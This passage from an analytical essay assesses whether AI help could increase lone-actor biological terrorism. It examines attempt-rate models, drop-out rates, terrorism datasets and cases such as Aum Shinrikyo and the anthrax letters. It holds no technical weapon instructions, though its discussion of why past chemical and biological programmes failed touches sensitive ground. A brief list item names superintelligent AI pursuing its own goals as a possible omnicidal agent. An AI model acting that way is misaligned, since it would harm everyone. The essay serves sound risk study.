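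Amodei replies that these findings are compatible with a negative correlation. If an attack takes great ability, only very able people will succeed at it, however few of them want to try. In the invented country before AI, there are 9,990 willing but unskilled people for every willing and skilled one, yet a study of successful attackers would include only skilled people. Amodei predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, many less able people would attempt these attacks, just as they already commit crimes such as school shootings.

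This reply works well for plagues but less well for the people in these studies, since fighting in a militia does not require a degree. Krueger and Malečková themselves raise the possibility that organisations pick the best educated of their volunteers. But Gambetta and Hertog doubt that groups sought out engineers for their technical skills. They give more weight to thwarted ambition, in countries where graduates could not find the careers they expected, and to a mindset that favours order and certainty. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good prospects, they were not over-represented. That fits Amodei's point about having a lot to lose, but it also means that a degree alone is a poor sign that someone has a lot to lose.

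Righetti assumes the opposite correlation, because biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and people are more likely to attempt something when they expect to succeed. The GovAI model puts the attempt rate at about 0.3 per million people per year for biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.03 for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 for others. Of the eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model, four thought technical education made people less likely to radicalize, for instance because it tends to bring financial success, and two argued the reverse.

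Amodei and Righetti could both be right, because Amodei's correlation concerns the wish to kill, whereas Righetti's rates cover people who start work on a virus. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic but has no hope of success is unlikely to start. But if biologists try more often mainly because they expect to succeed, an AI system that gave novices the same confidence should close much of the gap. Righetti allows for only a little of this, since the two less skilled groups are still at a fifth and a fifteenth of the biologists' rate even with AI coaching.

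### Killing some people, many people or everyone

Americans commit between five and eight homicides per 100,000 people each year, but few killers want to kill strangers in large numbers, and fewer still want to kill everyone. In *Agential Risks* (2016, published under the name Phil Torres), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die. That rules out most states and political terrorists, because they want to change the world and go on living in it.

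Torres describes five types of agent that might press such a button:

- superintelligent AI, acting on its own goals;
- idiosyncratic actors, who have a personal grievance or delusion;
- ecoterrorists, who think that nature would be better off without people or without industry;
- religious terrorists, above all those who believe that the world must end in order to be saved;
- rogue states, which are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to cause extinction.

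Torres thinks the idiosyncratic actors are probably the most numerous. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, but they had planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a zoning dispute, drove an armoured bulldozer through his town for more than two hours in 2004, and he was the only person who died. A person with that temperament might want to wreck civilization without wanting to kill anybody.

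People with the same motive can have different aims. Kaczynski and James Lee both acted in the name of nature. Kaczynski wanted to dismantle industrial society, and deaths would have been a side effect. Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted people to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore classifies dangerous people by aim: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war, or causing extinction.

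A contagious disease is useless to someone who wants to kill only particular people, because it spreads to other people too. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Lone actors may be more willing to use a contagious disease, since they have fewer allies to protect. The most likely users are people who want to kill as many as possible and do not care who dies. An attacker could also cause more harm than intended, for example by starting a pandemic while trying to infect one city.

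Torres guesses what people would do with a button from what they did with guns, bombs and a bulldozer. Willingness to press a button is also a weak test, because pressing one takes no effort. Righetti distinguishes people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take real steps to build a pathogen. Each group is presumably much smaller than the one before. As AI takes over more of the work, an attack becomes more like pressing a button, and more people might carry it out.

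### How few people join violent movements

In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman asks why there are so few Muslim terrorists, given how easy terrorism is. The book opens with an attack that millions of people could carry out at a day's notice. In 2006, a recent graduate of the University of North Carolina drove a rental car into a crowded part of the campus, planning to kill as many students as possible.

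Kurzman estimates that Islamist terrorists recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims over 25 years, and fewer than one in 100,000 in the decade after September 2001. A review that quotes these figures, Religioscope's *book sociologists seeks to explain the dearth of extremist muslim terrorism* (2011), adds that most would-be militants received little training and dropped out. Kurzman's *Facing Hostility from most of World's 1.8 bn Muslims, Al-Qaida, Islamic State* (2021) found that Al-Qaida and Islamic State still attracted few recruits.

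Among a billion Muslims, one in 100,000 is still 10,000 people. Over ten years, that is about one recruit per million people per year, which is about 30 times the GovAI figure for science and engineering graduates who start work on an epidemic weapon, and three times the figure for biologists. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. These movements had money, propaganda and a cause, and they asked much less of recruits than months of laboratory work. Building an epidemic weapon is lonelier and harder, so it would probably attract far fewer people.

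### Estimating the attempt rate

Righetti counts someone as attempting to make an epidemic weapon if they put at least a month of serious effort into it, since nobody could finish the work in less time. Nobody has a record of these attempts, so Righetti estimates their rate from reference classes, which are sets of comparable events that researchers can count.

| Comparison | Cases per million people per year | Use in the estimate |
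|---|---|---|
| Graduates who pursued biological weapons, 1993–2024 | 0.01 | Roughly right |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 0.0025 | Roughly right |
| Airline pilots who tried to crash a passenger plane | 0.3 | More than ten times too high |
| American serial killers, 1980s | 0.3 | More than ten times too high |
| American serial killers, early 2010s | 0.05 | More than ten times too high |
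| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 | More than ten times too high |
| Americans acting on beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.0005 | Probably too low |
| Survey answers about laboratory biologists | 10 | Too high |
| Survey answers about non-experts | 0.1 | Too high |

The closest comparison comes from a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, which lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, which suggests six or seven graduates over 30 years among about 21 million people. Most of them were not trying to cause an epidemic, but other cases probably went unrecorded, and Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel.

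For the estimate from beliefs, Righetti uses the relative sizes of online communities to guess that about 450,000 Americans hold misanthropic, apocalyptic or radical environmentalist views whose extreme versions could justify an epidemic. Data on jihadists, far-right killers and disruptive climate protesters suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists act on their beliefs in a given year. Perhaps 10% to 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic. The result is about one attempt per decade in the United States. The estimate leaves out people with no ideology, such as many of Torres's idiosyncratic actors.

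Finally, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month working on an epidemic weapon in 2026. Their typical answer for biologists was 10 per million, which would mean 1.5 attempts a year among the 150,000 biologists. Two answers implied a rate of one in a thousand, or 150 biologists a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and gives the survey less weight than the reference classes.

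The final values have ranges of 0.03 to 3 per million for biologists and 0.003 to 0.3 per million for science and engineering graduates. Superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a range about three times higher for the graduates, from 0.01 to 1 per million.

The GovAI report is also internally inconsistent. Its main text gives the rate of presidential assassination plots as 32 per 400 million people per year, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix correctly divides the same 32 plots by the total number of years American adults have lived since the Second World War, and gets one per 400 million people per year. The appendix also concludes that the overall attempt rate is about one in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. That is 30 times lower than the value the model uses for graduates and 300 times lower than the one for biologists.

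The lower figure fits the reference classes better. Righetti thinks that attempts at epidemic terrorism are more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, but the model's rate for graduates is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States. If the model's rates apply to everyone in each group, they also imply two or three attempts a year among the roughly 220 million people in all three groups, or about 80 in 30 years. That is six times the number of recorded cases involving any biological agent other than toxins. The appendix's rate implies about seven attempts over the same 30 years.

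On the other hand, the record may miss most attempts. A person who reads, orders equipment and gives up after six weeks may never come to anyone's attention, and police do not have to report every plot they stop. For ricin, a plant poison, public records show about one American incident every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions. If cases involving viruses were as badly under-recorded, a figure of 80 attempts would be too low. The evidence therefore allows either figure, and government agencies with unpublished records can better choose between them.

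The attempt rate can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no connection to a group. Amodei notes that mass murder follows fashions, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings more common later, and that no new technology explains the change. Killers seem to copy one another. Better detective work may account for some of the decline in serial killing, but guns were already available before mass shootings became more common. A method can remain unpopular for decades and then spread. COVID-19, however, does not appear to have increased interest in biological attacks within al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

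### How long would-be attackers persevere

A month of work is unlikely to be enough for a novice. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required time doubles, so the share still working after t months is roughly 1/t.

| Time since starting | Share still working | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | – |
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
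| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

Much of the evidence comes from the researcher Rose Hadshar, who estimated how long past plotters had worked on their plots. In 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. In 14 plots by lone actors, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months but only about 7% lasted a year. These figures are minimums because arrests cut many of the plots short. As a check, Righetti also looked at ordinary undertakings such as New Year's resolutions, which about half of the people in one study said they were still keeping after a year. The share of terrorists who would persist that long at something so much harder is probably lower.

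Plots that reach a database probably lasted longer than average, since people who gave up early left no trace, so the true drop-out rate could be higher. But people drawn to biological weapons may be unusually patient, and Righetti cites research finding that the most independent lone actors plan for longer and seek more destructive weapons. The model applies the same curve to biologists and novices, though a biologist who is making progress seems less likely to quit.

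Without advanced AI, most of the danger from novices comes from the few who persist. In the expert survey, the typical estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Combined with the drop-out rates, these answers imply that 63% of successes would come from people who worked for at least a year.

AI could change this by making the work faster. Righetti gives an example with ten would-be attackers, eight of whom give up after one month and two after three. One month allows one try with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three tries in the first month, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number nearly triples to 5, even though nobody keeps trying for longer.

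AI can shorten an attack only so much, because software cannot speed up deliveries or biological processes. An attack that once took two years might still take six months, by which time five in six of those who lasted the first month would have quit. AI might also keep people going by solving problems that would otherwise discourage them. Righetti mentions that AI could increase motivation but does not include this in the model.

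### Whether disturbed people would choose a virus

Amodei writes that "the best objection", which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that bad actors may not use the ability AI gives them. The unskilled people who would gain the most are often disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker, does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It could also take months of patient work, even with AI help.

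The evidence supports some parts of this objection more than others. Fear of infection would not deter people who expect to die, as many mass shooters do. The difficulty of choosing victims seems to have mattered to organised groups, but it matters less to someone who hates everyone. The points about fantasies and patience are consistent with the way killers copy earlier killers and with the drop-out rates. These two points suggest that most people who want to commit a massacre would keep using guns and vehicles.

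Amodei accepts that the objection may prove correct but considers it "very flimsy protection to rely on". He argues that people's motives can change for any reason or none, and that attackers have already used AI in other kinds of violence. Ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of September 2001, will put in a great deal of time and effort. Biology may eventually allow more selective attacks, which would attract people who now have no use for a disease. And a rare motive "only has to materialize once". Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk that someone among millions of people will carry out a major one within a few years.

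The reply about ideological terrorists is the least relevant to low-resource actors. The hijackers had an organisation that chose, trained and paid them, and even al-Qaeda's leaders at first hesitated over the plan because of its scale and complexity. A committed extremist working alone would not have that support. Kaczynski is a better example because he kept up his campaign alone for 17 years.

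The attempt rate determines whether a rare motive is likely to appear within a few years. If AI enabled all 20 million people in Righetti's group of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus in six months, three of them would start work in a typical five-year period at the model's rate of 0.03 per million. About 16% of those who start last six months, so there is about a 38% chance that at least one of them would last that long. At the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, the chance is under 2%. Amodei's "few years" is reasonable at the model's rate but much too short at the appendix's rate, unless AI itself makes more people want to try.

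## The record of lone attackers and of chemical and biological terrorism

Lone attackers have nearly always used guns, bombs, vehicles or fire. The deadliest have killed more than a hundred people. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known biological attack by a lone suspect, killed five.

### Spaaij's count

The most widely cited figures on lone attackers come from the sociologist Ramón Spaaij's *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2012). Its dataset covers 88 people who carried out at least 198 attacks between 1968 and 2010 in 15 countries, most of them in Europe and North America. That is about five attacks a year, and 1.8% of the 11,235 terrorist incidents in those countries over the same period.

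The 198 attacks killed at least 123 people, including some of the attackers. That comes to 0.62 deaths per attack, compared with about 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the 15 countries. Lone attackers carried out 1.8% of all terrorist attacks in those countries but caused about 0.7% of the deaths.

Some retellings get these numbers wrong. Harwood, in *The “Lone Wolf” Terror Trap*, gives the rate as .062 deaths per attack, which would mean about 12 deaths in 198 attacks, but Nidal Hasan alone killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009. War on the Rocks, a website about defence, correctly gives 0.62. Harwood also wrongly describes the 11,235 incidents as worldwide, which makes lone attacks look rarer than they were.

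A few attackers account for a large share of the attacks and deaths. Five of the 88 attackers carried out 89 of the attacks, including 30 by a bomber in Italy whom police never identified and 16 by Theodore Kaczynski. The five deadliest killed 54 of the 123 victims. The deadliest of all, the white supremacist Joseph Paul Franklin, killed 18 people over several years.

In July 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in a single day. Adding that attack to the 198 attacks would raise the average from 0.62 deaths per attack to 1.0.

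Lone attacks increased from 30 in the 1970s to 73 in the 2000s, but Spaaij found no sign that they were becoming deadlier. They increased much faster outside the United States (from 8 to 41) than inside it (from 22 to 32). Part of the increase may come from better records, because one of the databases Spaaij used left out purely domestic attacks before 1998.

### Which attacks count

Spaaij counts only people who acted alone, outside any organisation, and for a political, ideological or religious cause. This is narrower than the definition of a lone actor as one to five people.

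Timothy McVeigh's bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people. Spaaij leaves it out of his count of lone attacks because an accomplice, Terry Nichols, helped to prepare it. Including it would raise the total from 123 deaths to 291 and the average to about 1.5 per attack, almost the same as for terrorism in general. The finding that lone attackers are less deadly than groups depends on how researchers classify McVeigh and Nichols. Christopher Hewitt, whom Spaaij discusses, counts groups of up to three people as unaffiliated individuals. Under that definition, unaffiliated individuals caused 7% of American terrorism deaths between 1955 and 1977, and 26% between 1978 and 1999.

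Motives are harder to establish than numbers of attackers. Spaaij tried to exclude ambiguous cases, but the dataset includes Hasan, whose motive the same book describes as unclear. Without Hasan, the average falls to 0.56 deaths per attack. An earlier version of the dataset, used in *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2010), had 74 cases, and the attacker's motive was unknown in 40% of them.

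A terrorism database might omit an attacker whose motive is unclear. Craciunas and Muro (2025) give the example of Axel Rudakubana, who stabbed three girls to death in Southport, England, in 2024. He owned an al-Qaeda training manual and had made the biological toxin ricin, but prosecutors could not identify a cause that he was fighting for. His motive hardly matters to the argument about AI uplift, but the case is revealing because he chose to attack with a knife even though he had ricin at home.

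### Newer counts

A dataset from Chatham House (2016), a research institute in London, covers 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. Lone attackers killed 195 people in 72 attacks, or 2.7 per attack, more than four times Spaaij's average. Breivik killed 77 of them, and without him the average is 1.7. Two-thirds of the attacks killed nobody. The institute reports an average of 1.99 deaths per plot, which implies that about a quarter of the plots never became attacks.

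HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* describes a larger dataset of 923 attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024. About half took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 18% in North America. The North American share amounts to roughly 11 attacks a year, compared with three a year in the United States in Spaaij's data for the 2000s. Some of the increase may be real, but the datasets draw on different sources and probably define lone-actor attacks differently.

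Researchers also disagree about whether lone attackers are less deadly than groups. In Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly*, the political scientist Brian Phillips combines Spaaij's cases with attacks by terrorist groups in the same 15 countries. The average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many, but which kind was deadlier varied by country.

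In the United States, lone attackers seem to be deadlier than those acting in groups. Turner, Chermak and Freilich's *An Empirical Examination on the Severity of Lone-Actor Terrorist Attacks* (2023) compares 230 fatal terrorist incidents and finds that those by lone actors were more severe. According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, people acting in groups caused about 0.6 deaths for every death caused by a lone actor. For deaths and injuries together, the figure was about 0.3.

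These results are compatible with Spaaij's, because the American study leaves out attacks that killed nobody. Lone attackers may fail more often than groups and still kill more people when they succeed. An estimate of expected harm has to include failed attacks, so Spaaij's method is more suitable even though his numbers are older.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, 57 of them in Western countries. Lone actors carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the West over the last five years. Even if they caused all 57 Western deaths in 2025, that would be only 1% of the world total, though lone attackers elsewhere would add to that share. Four organisations caused about 70% of the deaths worldwide.

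The figures of 93% and 1.8% are compatible. The first covers only fatal attacks in recent years, while the second covers all attacks, most of which hurt nobody, and goes back to the decades when organisations such as the IRA in Britain and ETA in Spain carried out bombing campaigns.

Two attacks caused half of the terrorism deaths in the West in 2025. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans in January and killed 14 people, and two gunmen killed 15 at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December.

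A tracker of "nihilistic violent extremism" covers people more like those who most worry Amodei. This is violence by people who hate society in general and make no political demands. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), from the American research laboratory PERIL, reports 210 such plots and attacks since 2014, with 228 people killed. There were eight in 2023 and 69 in 2026 up to mid-November. Recent cases are easier to find than old ones, which may exaggerate the growth, and the tracker does not count lone actors separately. Schools were the target in 70% of the 210 cases, as one would expect if people with this outlook copy earlier massacres.

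### Foiled plots and police stings

Completed attacks are only part of the record. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026), the authorities foiled 68% of terrorist plots by adults between 2022 and 2025, and 97% of plots that involved a minor. They therefore stopped about two plots for each attack that adults carried out, and about 32 for each completed attack that involved a minor. A dataset of completed attacks would miss nearly all of the young plotters. AI might help these plotters in particular, since the Institute finds that their plots are less well planned.

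People acting alone are harder to stop. The Institute found that they were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. One reason is that, as War on the Rocks explains, prosecutors can charge a group with conspiracy even if everything it has done so far would otherwise be legal, but one person cannot conspire alone. Another is that a lone attacker has no accomplice who might reveal the plan.

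Foiled plots are difficult to interpret because nobody knows what would have happened if the police had waited. Some plotters would have given up or failed, and some plots would never have existed without the police. Harwood, a writer for the American Civil Liberties Union, cites later research by Spaaij and Mark Hamm that found informants or undercover agents had helped or encouraged at least 15 supposed lone attackers in the United States between 2001 and 2013, about a quarter of the American cases since September 2001. In one case, a mentally ill man planned with undercover FBI agents to fly explosives into the Pentagon on model aircraft. Harwood argues that the man could not have devised or carried out the plan alone.

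Such cases inflate the number of plots. They are some evidence of willingness, since the people involved agreed to take part, but little evidence of what those people could have done without help.

### The deadliest attacks by one person

The attacks in this table are among the deadliest that one person has carried out in recent decades.

| Attack | People killed, apart from the attacker | Means |
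|---|---|---|
| Subway train in Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | Fire |
| Germanwings flight 9525, France, 2015 | 149 | Passenger plane |
| Happy Land social club, New York, 1990 | 87 | Fire |
| Promenade in Nice, France, 2016 | 86 | Truck |
| Oslo and the island of Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 77 | Bomb and guns |
| Concert in Las Vegas, United States, 2017 | 60 | Guns |
| Two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | 51 | Guns |

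All the attackers on the list used ordinary means, and none had to master a science. The Germanwings co-pilot needed professional training to be in the cockpit, and Breivik spent months preparing, but the two fires took almost no preparation.

The Daegu fire appears to have killed more people than any other single attack that investigators have firmly attributed to one person. Most of the victims were on a second train, which pulled in beside the burning one. The arsonist could not have planned that, and the same act at another time might have killed far fewer people.

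Higher death tolls attributed to one person are disputed. American investigators concluded that a co-pilot's actions brought down EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999 with 217 people on board, but the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. A more important case is the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. The company blamed a disgruntled employee. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) lists the leak as possible sabotage, while many other accounts blame poor maintenance and broken safety systems. If the company was right, one person killed thousands by releasing a poison that was already at the plant, without having to make a weapon.

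Allowing for a few accomplices also raises the maximum death toll. A circus fire in Niterói, Brazil, killed about 500 people in 1961. A court convicted three men of starting it, though some Brazilians still doubt that it was arson. The three men together would count as a lone actor under the GovAI definition.

Terrorism databases that require a political motive miss many of these cases. The Daegu arsonist was ill and angry, the Germanwings co-pilot was suicidal, and the man who burned down Happy Land had quarrelled with a former girlfriend. A dataset like Spaaij's would therefore omit the three deadliest attacks in the table, and probably the Las Vegas shooting, for which the FBI found no clear motive. Estimates of how many people one person can kill will be too low if they rely on such a dataset.

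The worst case on record killed about 200 people, so the damage ceiling for someone using ordinary means is at least that high. An outbreak that killed 10,000 people, the minimum for an epidemic under Righetti's definition, would be about 50 times as deadly as the Daegu fire.

### Attempts with chemical and biological weapons

The University of Maryland keeps a database called POICN of attempts by non-state actors to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its cases range from the first stages of a plot to completed attacks. Ackerman and Jacome reported in 2018 that it contained more than 517 cases since 1990.

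| Type of agent | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 400 |
| Biological | 107 |
| Radiological | 55 |
| Nuclear | 18 |

The rows add up to 580 because some cases involved more than one type. The original breakdown is labeled 1996 to 2016, but its total matches the total for the whole period since 1990.

Most of these cases had little chance of killing thousands of people. The most common attacks are small or medium-sized and use easily made chemicals. The most common biological weapons are simple toxins such as ricin, which cannot spread from one person to another. Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence that any non-state actor had ever caused mass casualties with a contagious disease. Righetti's count of 13 attempts since the 1990s is much smaller than 107, largely because it leaves out toxins.

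Ackerman and Jacome count 38 cases since 2012, or fewer than eight a year, down from about 22 a year between 1990 and 2011. Late reporting may explain part of the drop. The later cases look more serious, since the database's compilers judge 70% of those after 2011 to be of high concern, compared with 47% of those before.

Lone actors and small independent cells were behind 18 of the 38 recent cases, and 61% of these involved chemicals. But the most successful user of chemical weapons in those years was Islamic State, which used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria when it governed territory there and may have had access to government stockpiles.

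Databases treat threats and hoaxes differently, which can change the results substantially. In Spaaij's earlier study, the only lone attacker linked to an unconventional weapon was Muharem Kurbegovic, the "Alphabet Bomber", who threatened in 1974 to release nerve gas in populated areas but never did. Spaaij concluded that no empirical evidence supported the view that lone individuals are among the most likely users of weapons of mass destruction. But his dataset ended in May 2007, more than a year before the FBI publicly named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Adding Ivins would raise the number of cases from one to two and the number of deaths from zero to five.

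After the anthrax letters, people sent large numbers of envelopes containing harmless powder. A database that included all of them would show many biological "incidents" and almost no deaths per incident, but excluding them would leave out people who wanted to cause terror and perhaps lacked the skill to do more.

A biological attack can also go unnoticed because its effects may look like a natural outbreak, as happened in the largest biological attack in American history.

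### The Rajneeshees

In the early 1980s the followers of an Indian guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, built a commune in rural Oregon and fell into a dispute with their neighbours over land use. Some of the commune's leaders planned to win control of the county government by making other residents too ill to vote. In September and October 1984, as a trial run, they contaminated food at restaurants in the town of The Dalles with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill, and nobody died. The leaders did not repeat the attack on election day.

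The commune had several thousand residents, plenty of money and its own medical laboratory, which could legally buy bacteria. The group's skill came from a nurse who ran the commune's medical services and had some relevant training, but far less than a weapons programme would need.

The plotters' choice of disease was the main limit on the toll. They wanted people to stay at home for a few days, and salmonella rarely kills healthy adults. It also spreads between people less easily than a respiratory infection, so the outbreak ended once the contaminated food was gone. The case shows that people with modest skills can make hundreds of others ill. It doesn't show whether the plotters could have produced something deadly, because they chose not to on this occasion.

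Health officials investigated the outbreak and attributed it to careless food handling by restaurant workers. The attack became known a year later, after the commune's leadership split and Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. If they had stayed on good terms, the attack might still be recorded as ordinary food poisoning. Other small attacks may have gone unrecognised in the same way, although an attack that killed many people would be much harder to miss.

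### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources. The cult claimed about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. It recruited science graduates from good universities, bought land and equipment through its own companies, and, as a registered religion, received little police attention.

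Its biological programme failed completely. According to Ackerman and Jacome, the cult experimented with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Q fever and Ebola between 1990 and 1995. It released some of what it made, and nobody is known to have died. Ackerman and Jacome attribute this to crude delivery methods and strains that did not cause disease. The man in charge had been a graduate student in virology but had never worked on weapons, and a scientist in a cult cannot easily ask outside experts what is going wrong.

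The chemical programme was more successful. A chemist with a master's degree led the work on sarin, a nerve gas. The cult used it in Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people at the time, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Ackerman and Jacome put the Tokyo toll at 12 dead and more than 1,000 injured. Later death counts are slightly higher because some victims died years afterwards.

Accounts also differ on the number of injured, and many put it above 5,000. That figure comes from the 5,510 people who went to medical facilities. Doctors sent about 4,400 of them home as the "worried well", people who feared they had been exposed but had no symptoms.

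The Tokyo attack killed fewer people than it could have because the cult, expecting a police raid, prepared it in a hurry and used a very crude method to release the gas. Ackerman and Jacome stress the difference between a harmful substance and a weapon, since a group may have the substance but no good way to deliver it. Aum's nerve gas programme took years and cost millions, but it killed fewer people than the Happy Land arsonist killed in a few minutes.

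Aum's failure, despite ample money, premises and willingness, has become the standard example of how hard biological weapons are to make. But it is only one case, and poor management may have contributed as much as the difficulty of the biology. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, interfered in technical work and moved people between projects.

### The anthrax letters

The sender of the anthrax letters had the skill that Aum lacked. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters also disrupted the mail and closed a Senate office building.

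The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked on anthrax for decades at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, where he had access to a virulent strain and suitable equipment, and a legitimate reason to use both. Ackerman and Jacome describe the material in the letters as sophisticated and highly virulent. They consider such insiders especially dangerous because one employee may have opportunities that a large terrorist group does not.

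Sending the anthrax by letter limited the number of victims. Ackerman and Jacome call letters an unsophisticated means of delivery and note that the anthrax "was not dispersed at a catastrophic scale". Anthrax also does not spread from person to person, and doctors could treat people who had been exposed. In some of the letters, the sender told the recipient what they contained or advised taking an antibiotic, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. The five deaths are therefore a poor measure of what somebody with the same skills and a different aim could have done.

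The case against Ivins was never tested in court, because he killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. Investigators had spent years investigating another scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If Ivins was innocent or had help, the record no longer includes its clearest example of a lone biological attacker. Whoever produced the spores still needed specialist training and a laboratory.

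## Whether attacks are rare because few are willing or because few are able

Chemical and biological attacks may be rare because few people could carry them out, or because many could but hardly any wanted to. The number of attempts is the number of people able multiplied by the rate at which they try, so a low total does not show which factor is low.

Suppose that the world has seen one serious attempt in 20 years. Either of these invented worlds would produce that record:

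| | Ability is scarce | Will is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| People able | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Attempt rate per million people per year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Attempts before AI | One in 20 years | One in 20 years |
| Attempts if AI makes 10 million people able | 100 a year | One in 10 years |

The last row is based on the assumption that people who become able to attack are as willing to do so as those who were already able. If attacks have been rare because few people were able to carry them out, their past rarity is a poor guide to a future with AI. It is a better guide if few people were willing, because most of the rarity would then persist.

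David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. He answered that most people are "busy" and do not want to commit it.

### Easy methods that few people use

The argument that attacks are rare because few people are willing starts from methods that take no special skill. In May 2010, days after Faisal Shahzad's car bomb failed to explode in Times Square, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?* why the United States had seen so few attacks since 2001 if terrorism was so easy. He answered that plots are harder to organise than films suggest, that terrorists are much rarer than politicians had implied, and that small attacks no longer served al-Qaeda's purposes.

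Two of these answers apply mainly to organisations, which have to hold a conspiracy together and impress their supporters. According to a Slate essay quoted in *Why Is Terrorism so Hard?* (Schneier, 2009), even the September 11 plot looks like a stupid plan that succeeded through luck. But Schneier thought terrorism was easy for a loner who only wanted "to go out with a bang". That leaves the small number of willing people as the explanation for why attacks by loners are rare.

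The political scientist John Mueller had already applied similar reasoning to unconventional weapons in his essay *A False Sense of Insecurity?* (2004). He found it remarkable that nobody had carried out a chemical or biological attack in Israel if such attacks were as easy and attractive to terrorists as some experts claimed. Their absence is good evidence that they were not both easy and attractive, but it does not show whether they were hard, unattractive or both. The argument about AI uplift rests on the assumption that they were hard.

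More recent American figures show that attackers strongly prefer familiar weapons. In *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon?*, published by Global Security Review, the homeland security analyst Justin Leopold-Cohen uses University of Maryland data on 366 terrorist incidents between January 2023 and September 2024. More than 90% involved guns, fire or bombs, and only six involved vehicles. The ten chemical incidents included six letters laced with fentanyl, an attempted ricin poisoning and a novelty stink spray. Leopold-Cohen concludes that would-be attackers will keep choosing cheaper and more effective weapons, and that worry about scientifically advanced attacks is close to fearmongering.

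The 366 incidents in 21 months, including those with stink spray, occurred among about 265 million American adults, a rate of about 0.8 per million adults per year. Public mass shootings are some 50 times rarer, at about 0.015 per million. The fact that easy methods go unused is good evidence that few people want to kill on a large scale, but those few could still be too many. If 20 million people became able to cause an epidemic, and they were as likely to attempt it as American adults are to commit a mass shooting, there would be an attempt about every three years.

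### Whether easy methods are a fair test

Easy methods may not appeal to the people who want to do the most harm. Shooting ten people achieves nothing for someone who hopes to end civilization. People who want publicity or political concessions can get them with ordinary weapons, and would lose supporters by starting a plague. On this view, the record of gun and bomb attacks doesn't show how many people would use a far deadlier weapon, because those people are holding off until they can get one.

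Schneier's point about small attacks partly supports this, since al-Qaeda seems to have passed them up as too unimpressive. But Islamic State later urged its followers to attack with knives and vehicles, so terrorists did not keep insisting on spectacle. Most people who commit massacres also do not choose the weapons that would kill the most people, which suggests that they have other aims. A group waiting for a deadlier weapon could still exist, and it would leave almost no trace until the weapon was available.

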